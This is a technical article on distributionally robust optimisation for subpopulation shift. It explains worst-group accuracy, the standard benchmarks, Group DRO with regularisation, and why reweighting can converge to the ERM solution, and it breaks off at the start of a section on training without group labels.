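# Distributionally robust optimisation for subpopulation shift: worst-group accuracy, Group DRO and DORO

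## Subgroups, worst-group accuracy and the benchmark datasets

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for training statistical models, including neural networks, when later data may differ from the training data. Ordinary training makes a model as accurate as possible on average over the training examples, whereas DRO optimises its performance in the worst case within a set of distributions that later data might follow. Machine-learning researchers use DRO mainly to address classifiers that are right nearly all the time overall but often wrong on some small, recognisable part of the data.

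CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is the standard example. The task is to tell whether the person pictured has blond hair. The training set holds 162,770 images: 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. A network that has learned to recognise men can answer "not blond" for every man and be right about 98% of them. Researchers call such a link between an attribute (here, sex) and the label a spurious correlation, because it holds for most training examples but fails in some groups. Models typically learn to rely on the feature "man" because blond men are so rare, according to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025).

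Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a ResNet50, a common image network, on this task in the ordinary way. It classified 94.8% of all test images correctly, but only 41.1% of those showing blond men, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Errors on blond men barely affect the average because this group makes up only 1,387 / 162,770 = 0.85% of the data. A 59% error rate for the group adds 0.0085 × 0.59 ≈ 0.005, or half a percentage point, to the overall error rate. Misclassifying every blond man would add only 0.85 percentage points.

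### From average risk to worst-case risk

Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on input x with correct label y. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters with the lowest mean loss over the n training examples:

θ_ERM = argmin_θ (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Every example has the same weight, so a group influences the result in proportion to its size. That is reasonable if the later data contain the groups in the same proportions, but often they do not. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks for changing data, gives the usual formal description of this problem, called subpopulation shift. Each group g has a fixed distribution P_g. The training data follow the mixture Σ_g p_g P_g, and the test data follow Σ_g q_g P_g, with the same groups but different proportions. This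 definition excludes test data from a group absent in training, such as a new hospital, which *WILDS* treats separately as domain generalisation.

For a model that is already trained, the effect of such a shift is easy to work out. If R_g(θ) is the expected loss, or risk, on group g, then

R_test(θ) − R_train(θ) = Σ_g (q_g − p_g) R_g(θ)

The CelebA network above is 94.8% accurate overall and 41.1% accurate on blond men, so it must be about 95.3% accurate on everyone else. If blond men made up a tenth of the pictures, its overall accuracy would fall to about 90%, and if they made up half, to 68%. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) analyses the general case. The change in overall risk depends on how far the proportions move, how much the groups' risks differ, and whether the proportions shift towards groups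 with high or low risk. If a model has equal risk on all groups, changing the proportions does not change its overall risk.

Usually nobody knows the new group proportions in advance, so we consider the worst case. The worst-group risk of a model is the largest of its group risks, max_g R_g(θ), and its worst-group accuracy is the smallest of its group accuracies. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that, for a fixed model and fixed group distributions, the true worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any mixture of the groups. The bound does not cover changes in a group's own distribution P_g, such as different haircuts among blond men or different lighting in their photographs.

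The group with the highest risk can also differ from the group with the lowest accuracy, since a few very confident mistakes may give one group the highest mean loss while another has a higher error rate. Some mismatch is unavoidable because training uses the loss and evaluation uses accuracy.

DRO in its general form replaces the mean in ERM with a maximum:

min_θ max_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_{(x,y)∼Q} [ℓ(θ; x, y)]

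Here 𝒬 is the uncertainty set, the set of test distributions on which the model should perform well. For each θ, the inner step finds the distribution in 𝒬 on which the model does worst. The outer step then picks the θ with the lowest worst-case loss. Strictly, the inner maximum is a supremum, because the worst distribution may be a limit that 𝒬 does not contain.

The DRO objective depends on the choice of 𝒬. If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as ERM. If it contains all mixtures of known groups, the inner maximum equals the worst-group risk, because the risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks and cannot exceed the largest of them. This version is Group DRO. If the groups are unknown, 𝒬 can contain every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. This covers many more shifts, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that it can produce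 overly pessimistic models optimised for implausible distributions.

### Group labels and overlapping groups

Research on subpopulation shift considers two settings, depending on whether the training algorithm knows the groups. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021), a paper on DRO for data with outliers, calls them domain-aware and domain-oblivious. In the domain-aware setting, each training example is a triple (x, y, g), where g is the group label. In the domain-oblivious setting, the algorithm sees only (x, y) and may not know how many groups exist. Group labels can be missing because the attribute is hard to extract from the input, or because nobody has identified all the attributes that matter.

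"Without group labels" refers only to training. Computing worst-group accuracy still requires group labels on the test set, and many methods that train without them use a validation set with group labels to tune their settings. The comparison in *Optimal Transport Reweighting* lists seven methods that use group labels for validation but not training, and four that use them for both. The model usually receives no group label at test time.

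A second choice is whether groups may overlap. Zhai and colleagues illustrate it with two attributes, race (White or Others) and sex. The non-overlapping groups are White men, White women, other men and other women. The overlapping groups are White, Others, Male and Female, and each person belongs to two of them. Overlapping groups are larger and so easier to measure, but a failure confined to one combination, such as other women, is averaged with better results in both the Others and Female groups.

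Overlapping groups also may not cover all the data. In the comment dataset described below, most comments belong to no group, so a lower bound on accuracy over mixtures of the groups does not apply to them.

### The datasets

Sagawa and colleagues made the artificial Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of the photographs in one collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious attribute. Some of the labels are wrong. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Its 4,795 images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Because these proportions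 differ from those in training, Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the group accuracies by the training proportions. They also acknowledge that a real validation set would probably be as skewed as the training set, which would make tuning harder and noisier.

Papers define groups in CelebA in two ways. Sagawa and colleagues, and most later work on spurious correlations, use the four combinations of sex and hair colour. Zhai and colleagues use 16 overlapping groups, formed by crossing each of eight features (male, female, young, old, attractive, not attractive, straight hair, wavy hair) with blond and not blond. They include sex and age as protected attributes, attractiveness because it is the most subjective label in the dataset and may carry the annotators' biases, and hair style because a network that looks at hair may confuse shape with colour. In their experiments,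 ERM models misclassified about 20% of blond people with straight hair.

Blond men are the smallest group in both versions, but worst-group accuracies from the two are not interchangeable. The 16 groups include the original four, so a model's worst-group accuracy over the 16 is never higher than its worst-group accuracy over the four.

In MultiNLI, a text dataset, the model is given two sentences and must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often used negation for contradictions, so a model can learn to predict contradiction from the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" alone. Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word gives six groups. Sagawa and colleagues train on 206,175 examples, of which only 1,521 are in the smallest group, implications with a negation word. They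 could not use the official test set, because its labels are not public and its leaderboard does not report group accuracies. Instead, they pooled the public data and split it again into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, which leaves about 900 test examples in the smallest group.

CivilComments-WILDS is a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic. It has 269,038 training comments, 45,180 validation comments and 133,782 test comments. Its 16 groups combine each of eight identities that a comment may mention (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White) with each of the two labels. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. They are based on the text rather than the author, since the aim is a classifier that does not treat a mention of Muslims, for example, as a sign of toxicity. The smallest group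 is toxic comments that mention other religions, with 1,003 training examples and 520 test examples.

Koh and colleagues caution that, in this benchmark, comments about one identity may be harder or more subjective to judge than comments about another. A low score on a group can then reflect disagreement among the annotators as well as a fault in the model, and no training method will remove the part caused by disagreement.

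COMPAS is a much smaller, tabular dataset of criminal defendants, used to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. Zhai and colleagues train on 5,049 records and use four overlapping groups, White, Others, Male and Female, without crossing them with the label. They give no group sizes. The dataset is a weak test of subgroup failure, since their ERM model's worst-group accuracy is within half a point of its average accuracy. They also consider small tabular datasets insufficient for their purpose.

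| Dataset | Training examples | Groups | Smallest training group | Same group in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | Waterbirds on land: 56 (1.2%) | 642 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4, or 16 overlapping | Blond men: 1,387 (0.85%) | 180 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | Implication with negation: 1,521 (0.74%) | about 900 |
| CivilComments-WILDS | 269,038 | 16 overlapping | Toxic, other religions: 1,003 (0.37%) | 520 |
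| COMPAS | 5,049 | 4 overlapping | not reported | not reported |

### How noisy the measure is

The last column matters because a test set is a sample, and a group's measured accuracy would differ on another sample. If the true accuracy is a and the group has n test examples, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n).

Both *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) report 180 blond men in the CelebA test set. The percentages in Sagawa and colleagues fit that number, since 41.1% is 74 out of 180. At 90% accuracy, roughly what the best methods reach, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 180), or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 85.6% to 94.4%, and one photograph changes the accuracy by 0.56 points. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 1.2 points for waterbirds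 on land and 1.3 points for the smallest CivilComments group.

A comparison of two models is noisier still. If their errors were independent, the difference between two accuracies near 90% on 180 images would have a standard error of 3.2 points, so a lead of two or three points on CelebA could easily be due to chance. In practice, two networks tend to misclassify the same images, so a paired comparison, image by image, is more precise. That requires each model's individual predictions, not just the published accuracies.

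Repeating the training does not solve the problem either. Zhai and colleagues ran each method ten times on CelebA with different random seeds and report 95% confidence intervals for the mean. Those intervals capture the randomness of training but not of the test sample, because all ten runs are tested on the same 180 blond men. An unusually easy or hard set of photographs would shift all ten results in the same direction.

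Taking the minimum also biases the estimate downwards. The lowest of several noisy measurements is, on average, below the lowest true value, because a group can come last by chance. If 16 groups all have a true accuracy of 90% and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2.2 points, the expected minimum is about 86%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes a similar calculation and concludes that increasing the number of groups can only lower the expected worst-group accuracy. The bias is very small for an ERM model on CelebA, where accuracy is far lower for blond men than for any other group. It grows as a method makes the groups' accuracies more similar, so worst-group accuracy slightly understates how well the best methods work.

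Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this instability on large language models that classified text under different prompts. They gave every group the same number of test examples, so small groups could not be the cause. The worst group stayed the worst in fewer than half of the random resamples of the test data on CivilComments, but in about nine out of ten on MultiNLI, where the groups were ten genres. They then divided the same MultiNLI examples into random groups. As the number of groups rose from one to ten, the number of prompts with a statistically significant gain fell from 17 of 22 to none, even though the predictions had not changed.

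Benchmark designers have to balance dividing the data into finer groups against having enough examples in each group to measure accuracy. Koh and colleagues tripled the size of the CivilComments test set to measure worst-group accuracy better, merged several small identity groups into larger ones, and dropped psychiatric illness for lack of data. They note that models may do poorly on comments that mention several identities, and that the dataset is too small to estimate those accuracies well. Medical data can be even sparser. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a diabetes dataset in which almost half of the intersectional groups have fewer than 25 examples. With 25 examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is six percentage points.

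## Training when group labels are available: Group DRO and its regularisation

When every training example has a group label, the obvious remedy for a poor worst group is to train on the worst-group loss itself. Group DRO does this. If group g has n_g training examples, its empirical risk is their mean loss

R̂_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

and Group DRO picks the parameters for which the largest of these means is smallest:

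θ_DRO = argmin_θ max_g R̂_g(θ)

Because the Group DRO objective uses each group's mean loss, a group's size no longer determines its influence. The few blond men in CelebA can influence training as much as the many non-blond women, or more if the men's mean loss is higher.

### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Group DRO's uncertainty set contains infinitely many mixtures of the m groups, but the objective above only has to compare the m group risks, because a mixture's risk, Σ_g q_g R_g(θ), is linear in the weights q_g. Suppose one group has risk 0.2 and another 0.9. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the first to the second raises the mixture's risk by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, whatever the other weights are. Moving weight to the group with the highest risk therefore never lowers the mixture's risk, so the risk is greatest when that group has all the weight. Geometrically, the possible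 weight vectors form a simplex (a triangle for three groups), and a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner, where one group has weight one. If two groups tie for the highest risk, any mixture of them also reaches the maximum.

This argument holds for a fixed model. As training lowers the loss of the worst group, another group may become the worst, and several groups often tie for the highest loss at the best solution. Always training on the worst group can therefore mean switching back and forth between groups. An earlier Group DRO algorithm did this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their algorithm instead keeps a weight for every group and changes it gradually.

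### The online algorithm

The algorithm starts with equal group weights and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group g uniformly at random, and then a training example (x, y) from that group.
2. Compute the loss on the example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ(θ; x, y)), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the network, scaled by the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ(θ; x, y).

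The weight update is a form of exponentiated gradient ascent. The derivative of the mixture's loss with respect to q_g is the risk of group g, so the groups with the highest losses gain the most weight. Multiplying by an exponential keeps every weight positive.

CelebA has four groups, and each starts with a weight of 0.25. If η_q = 0.05 and the algorithm draws a photograph of a blond man with a loss of 2.0, the weight of his group becomes 0.25 × exp(0.05 × 2.0) = 0.2763. The four weights now sum to 1.0263, and dividing by this sum gives 0.269 for blond men and 0.244 for each other group. The algorithm then takes an ordinary gradient step on this photograph, multiplied by 0.269.

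Each step changes the weights only slightly, but the changes accumulate. A group's weight is proportional to exp(η_q × the sum of its losses so far). If the loss stayed at 2.0 for blond men and 0.1 for everyone else, the weight of blond men would reach about 46% after 40 steps and 97% after 200. In real training, the loss for blond men falls as their weight grows, and the ratio between two groups' weights stops changing once their losses are equal.

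In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches of examples instead of single ones and add momentum to the network's updates. Computing the loss and its gradient takes most of the time, so training time differs by less than 5% from that of ordinary training with the same number of passes over the data.

### The convergence guarantee

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound on how far the algorithm can be from the best possible solution. Let θ̄ be the average of the parameters over T steps. The expected amount by which the worst-group risk of θ̄ exceeds the lowest achievable worst-group risk is at most

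2m √(10 (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T)

where B_Θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. The bound shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With four groups and all three limits equal to one, it is 0.39 after 10,000 steps and 0.039 after a million.

The factor m in front comes from drawing groups uniformly. The algorithm samples only one group at each step, so its estimate of a given group's loss is zero most of the time and m times too large when that group is drawn. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, attribute the slow rate to the resulting variance in the gradients. The original algorithm needs on the order of m² log m / δ² examples to come within δ of the optimum. Zhang and colleagues reduce this to m log m / δ², either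 by drawing one example from every group in each round or by choosing a single group with a bandit algorithm, which balances trying every group against concentrating on the hardest. Little room remains for improvement, since Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, proved that every method needs at least on the order of m / δ² examples.

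Both of Zhang and colleagues' schemes fix the number of examples per round, at m or at one. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) allows the number to vary from round to round, as it might when the labels come from human annotators whose capacity changes. Its algorithm needs the same order of m log m / δ² examples for any fixed number of groups per round. These savings matter more for dozens of groups than for the four in CelebA. All of the guarantees assume convex losses, which deep networks do not have.

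With the Group DRO objective, one very hard group can determine the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore also study the average risk of the k worst groups, which equals the Group DRO objective when k is one. They also discuss a variant that subtracts from each group's risk the lowest risk any model could reach on that group. This correction could suit CivilComments, where disagreement among annotators is uneven.

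### Why the plain method fails on large networks

The guarantee concerns how well the algorithm minimises its objective. When the algorithm draws repeatedly from a fixed training set, that objective is the worst-group loss on the training examples. Modern networks usually have more parameters than training examples and can fit every example, including mislabelled ones, so they can make this loss almost zero even without Group DRO. If the loss on every example is zero, the average and worst-group losses are both zero, and the same network is optimal for ERM and Group DRO.

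Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this with three standard models. They trained ResNet50 for 50 epochs (passes over the training data) on CelebA and for 300 on Waterbirds, and the text model BERT for 20 epochs on MultiNLI. All the models had already been trained on other data. On CelebA, both ERM and Group DRO classified at least 99.9% of the blond men in the training set correctly, but only 41.1% of those in the test set. On MultiNLI, worst-group test accuracy was 65.7% with ERM and 66.4% with Group DRO.

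Training on the worst group could not fix this, because the networks already classified that group's training examples almost perfectly. The groups differed in their generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training and test data. A network can memorise every blond man in the training set and still rely on "man means not blond" when classifying a new photograph.

Waterbirds was an exception. Both networks fitted all the training images, yet worst-group test accuracy was 60.0% for ERM and 76.9% for Group DRO. The smallest group had 642 test images, so sampling error cannot explain the 17-point difference. The argument about zero loss shows only that the same solutions are optimal for both methods, and each method may still reach a different one.

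### Strong penalties and early stopping

Regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data, changes the outcome. Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms, an ℓ2 penalty and early stopping. The penalty adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, which discourages large parameters. They raised λ from the usual ResNet50 setting of 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted all the training data, and they stopped after one epoch for the image models and three for BERT.

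With the strong penalty on CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 37.8% for ERM (68 of the 180 blond men) and 86.7% for Group DRO (156 of the 180). Average test accuracy was 95.8% for ERM and 93.5% for Group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy in all the settings.

| Regularisation | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
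| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

Regularisation does not help ERM, and on the two image datasets it lowers worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group falls from 60.0% to 21.3% with the penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. A regularised network cannot fit every example, so the training objective determines which errors remain. ERM leaves the errors that raise the average loss least, and these fall on the smallest groups. Group DRO spreads errors more evenly across groups. Because regularisation also narrows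 the generalisation gap, most of Group DRO's benefit on the training data carries over to the test data.

With early stopping, Group DRO's average accuracy is slightly lower than ERM's, by 2.8 points on CelebA, 1.4 on MultiNLI and 0.6 on Waterbirds.

The best kind of regularisation depends on the model. For BERT, Sagawa and colleagues found that only early stopping improved worst-group accuracy. They also tried seven ℓ2 penalties from 0.01 to 10, and none did better than no penalty.

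Group DRO also improved worst-group accuracy when the groups were imperfectly specified. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with the related attribute "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses and smiling. These five attributes and the label gave 64 groups. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, 8 points lower than with the correct attribute but 41 points higher than with ERM.

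### Adjusting for group size

Even with strong regularisation, small groups generalise less well. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Equal training losses therefore do not lead to equal test losses, and it makes sense to fit the small groups more closely. Sagawa and colleagues do this by adding a term to each group's training loss:

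min_θ max_g [ R̂_g(θ) + C/√n_g ]

The term stands for the expected generalisation gap. Its form comes from learning theory, where bounds on such gaps often shrink with the square root of the sample size. The user has to tune the constant C.

In Waterbirds with C = 2, the term is 2/√56 = 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 2/√3498 = 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The two sums are equal only when the training loss is 0.23 lower on the small group than on the large one. In ERM the same terms would have no effect, because they would only add a constant to the average loss.

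The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%, a difference of two photographs. A smaller effect on CelebA is plausible, since even its smallest group has 1,387 images and the adjustment terms differ much less between groups. On Waterbirds, C = 2 roughly balanced the groups, while C = 4 was too large and favoured the small groups at the expense of the large ones. Sagawa and colleagues chose C by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so the validation set needs group labels too.

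### Upweighting small groups

A simpler way to use group labels is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's frequency, a form of importance weighting. All groups then have the same total weight, and the weights stay fixed during training. In CelebA, an image of a blond man counts about 52 times as much as an image of a non-blond woman. Sagawa and colleagues implemented this by drawing examples from each group with equal probability.

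They compared ERM, upweighting and Group DRO after searching over ℓ2 penalties and stopping times for each. Group DRO had a few more settings to choose from, because they also tuned C at one penalty strength. The table shows test accuracy for the selected models and, in brackets, the standard error due to the size of the test group.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, upweighting | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, upweighting | Average, Group DRO |
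|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) | 81.2 | 81.4 |

On the two image datasets, upweighting achieves most of the gain over ERM. Group DRO leads upweighting by 5.6 points on CelebA, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points if the errors are independent, so the lead may be due to chance. On Waterbirds, the lead of 3.4 points is about twice its standard error. The advantage is clear only on MultiNLI, where Group DRO leads by 12.9 points and upweighting does slightly worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasised the rare group there, which hurt performance on the others. Weighting groups equally leads to equal losses only if the groups are equally hard, whereas Group DRO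 adjusts the weights during training according to each group's loss.

For convex losses, fixed group weights can in principle do as well as Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the Group DRO solution also minimises the average loss over some fixed mixture of the groups. However, finding that mixture generally requires solving the Group DRO problem first.

For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. The counterexample has two data points, z₁ and z₂, and one parameter between 0 and 1. The Group DRO solution θ* has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the two losses gives a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. This can happen if both losses are 0.6 at θ*, while the losses on z₁ and z₂ are 0 and 1.0 at θ₁, and 1.0 and 0 at θ₂. The weighted average is then 0.6 at θ* for any weights, but at most 0.5 at whichever of θ₁ and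 θ₂ has zero loss on the more heavily weighted point, so minimising it never gives θ*. Convex losses could not behave like this, because they would sum to at most 1 at any point between θ₁ and θ₂, whereas these sum to 1.2 at θ*.

### Why reweighting can end at the ERM solution

Byrd and Lipton (2018) had already found, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, that weights can lose their effect in deep learning. They trained networks with weight ratios between the classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but for most ratios the result was eventually indistinguishable from training without weights. An ℓ2 penalty restored part of the effect, but dropout, a regularisation method that randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained importance weighting mathematically in *Understanding the role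 of importance weighting for deep learning*.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, who had proposed DORO a year earlier, extended the explanation to weights that change during training. They define generalised reweighting as any method that, at step t, gives each training example i a weight q_i^(t) and takes a gradient step on

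Σ_i q_i^(t) ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i), with Σ_i q_i^(t) = 1

ERM gives every example a weight of 1/n. Upweighting uses fixed but unequal weights. In Group DRO, each example's weight is the current weight of its group divided by the group's size.

The main assumption is that each example's weight converges to a positive limit during training. Zhai's doctoral thesis *Contextures* (2025), which restates the theory, explains that the limit must be positive because the final model depends on which examples are in the training set, and giving an example zero weight amounts to deleting it. DRO methods that train only on the highest-loss examples do not obviously meet this condition.

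The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model, f(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩, with squared loss, more parameters than training examples and linearly independent inputs. The gradient of the loss on example i is a multiple of the input x_i. Whatever the weights are, every step therefore moves θ by a linear combination of the training inputs, so the total movement from the starting point stays in their span. Exactly one point that θ can reach this way fits all the labels, so θ must converge to it if the training loss goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that the loss does go to zero when the step size is small enough and the weights satisfy the assumption.

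Suppose a model has three parameters that all start at zero, and its two training examples are the input (1, 0, 0) with label 1 and the input (0, 1, 0) with label −1. Training ends at θ = (1, −1, 0). Giving the second example ten times the weight makes the second parameter approach −1 sooner but doesn't change the final model.

Zhai and colleagues illustrated the result with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters by ERM, by importance weighting and by Group DRO, and all three methods converged to the same parameters.

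The result also extends from linear models to very wide, fully connected neural networks. The parameters of such a network move so little during training that it behaves almost like a linear model around its starting point. If the reweighted network and the ERM network start from the same parameters and are trained with squared loss, their outputs after long training differ by at most the order of d^(−1/4), where d is the width. This bound holds for any test input of length at most one and vanishes as the width goes to infinity.

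Classification requires a different argument, because its usual losses never reach zero. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), where the margin z is positive for a correct answer and grows with the model's confidence. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for deep networks, extends it to several classes. Training can always lower these losses by making the parameters larger, so the parameters grow without limit and only their direction can converge. For linear models with linearly independent inputs, Zhai and colleagues prove that the direction converges to the max-margin classifier, whose smallest margin over all training examples is as large as possible. This classifier does not depend on the weights given to the examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that a weight of 3 is equivalent to including an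 example three times, and copies of a point do not change the smallest margin.

### What regularisation and other losses change

An ℓ2 penalty breaks the equivalence, since the best solution then depends on the weights. For very wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues show that if the regularised network reaches a training loss below a small number c, its outputs differ from those of the unregularised ERM network by at most the order of √c. A penalty must therefore noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before the weights can make much difference. In the experiment with six digits, the three methods still converged to the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1, but not with a penalty of 10, which kept the training loss above zero. Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for wide networks with logistic loss, where a weak penalty leaves most predictions equal to those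 of a max-margin model.

This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA results, in which Group DRO improved performance on the worst group only when the network no longer fitted the training set perfectly. However, the theory concerns loss rather than accuracy. Their regularised Waterbirds model still classified 97.5% of its worst training group correctly, but a strong penalty keeps the parameters small, so the loss can stay well above zero even at high accuracy.

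Another remedy is to change the loss. Wang and colleagues attribute the vanishing effect of weights to the exponential tail of the logistic and cross-entropy losses. For a large margin z, the logistic loss is close to e^(−z), and multiplying it by a weight w gives e^(−(z − ln w)). The weight in effect shifts the margin by ln w, which is only about 4 for the ratio of 52 in CelebA. This fixed shift matters less and less as the margins grow without limit.

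They propose a loss that decreases as a power of the margin instead. Beyond a threshold β it equals

1 / [z − (β − 1)]^k

and below β it can be an ordinary convex loss. Multiplying 1/z^k by w is the same as dividing the margin by w^(1/k). That factor does not fade as the margins grow, and Wang and colleagues prove that for linear models the final direction depends on the weights.

The usual weights may then be too small. For k = 1, Wang and colleagues analyse two classes that form separate clusters in a space of very high dimension. Here, an example's influence on the final classifier grows only with the cube root of its weight. If one class has τ times as many training examples as the other, the examples of the smaller class therefore need a weight of about τ³. At a ratio of 10 to 1, this is about 1,000 instead of the usual 10. In the same setting, with a large enough imbalance, the max-margin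 classifier has an error of at least 1/8, while the error of the new method can approach zero.

Zhai and colleagues mention further options that the theory does not rule out, such as adding training data, starting from a better pretrained network, or using losses that enforce larger margins on smaller groups.

### How far the theory applies to real networks

The theorems describe linear models and extremely wide networks after unlimited training. Networks in practice have finite width, learn new features, and are trained for a limited time. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results for very wide networks may not apply to other networks, and that early stopping can help existing methods outperform ERM on some easy tasks. They add that these methods have not significantly improved on ERM on realistic benchmarks, even with early stopping.

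Zhai states in his thesis that the results also hold for gradient descent with momentum and for the Adam optimiser, as long as the training loss goes to zero. The simple argument for linear models covers momentum, because its steps are still combinations of the training inputs, but it does not cover Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately and can therefore leave the space that the inputs span.

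Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test with real networks. They trained ResNet50 on 2% of the CelebA training set (3,255 images, only 33 of them of blond men), without early stopping or a strong penalty, until the networks fitted every example. Their test set had 180 images from each of the four groups. The table shows means over ten runs, with standard errors for the worst group.

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
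|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.6 | 43.1 (2.9) |
| Cross-entropy, inverse-frequency weights | 79.3 | 43.1 (2.9) |
| Power-law loss, weights raised to the power 2.5 | 82.4 | 53.3 (1.5) |
| Cross-entropy with Group DRO | 84.8 | 60.4 (2.4) |
| Power-law loss with Group DRO | 86.7 | 66.5 (1.9) |
| Cross-entropy on equal-sized groups | 82.3 | 72.1 (8.6) |

The prediction holds almost exactly for fixed weights, which changed neither figure by more than 0.3 points. It does not hold for Group DRO, which raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points even though the networks fitted all the training data. Group DRO also helped without strong regularisation on Waterbirds. These networks differ from those in the theory because they were pretrained, had ordinary width, and trained on small batches for a limited time, but neither study isolates which of these differences is responsible.

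The power-law loss improved both weighting and Group DRO, so the exponential-tail explanation seems relevant to real networks. The loss's advantage largely disappears with early stopping. In a separate comparison on the same data with inverse-frequency weights, early-stopped networks had an average accuracy over the groups of 84.9% with cross-entropy and 84.0% with the power-law loss.

The last row of the table comes from undersampling, which discards images from the larger groups until all four are the same size. This changes the training set, so the equivalence theorems do not apply. Undersampling left only 132 images for training and still gave the highest mean worst-group accuracy. But its standard error of 8.6 points is too large to show that undersampling is better than Group DRO with the power-law loss.

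## Training without group labels: CVaR and chi-squared DRO

Operators of speech recognisers and keyboard apps rarely have the group labels that Group DRO needs. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava et al., 2018) proposed training for the worst case over all distributions near the training distribution. This protects any sufficiently large group, even if no one has identified it.

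They consider a service that retrains its model in rounds and loses the users it serves badly. If λ_g^(t) is the expected number of users from group g in round t, then

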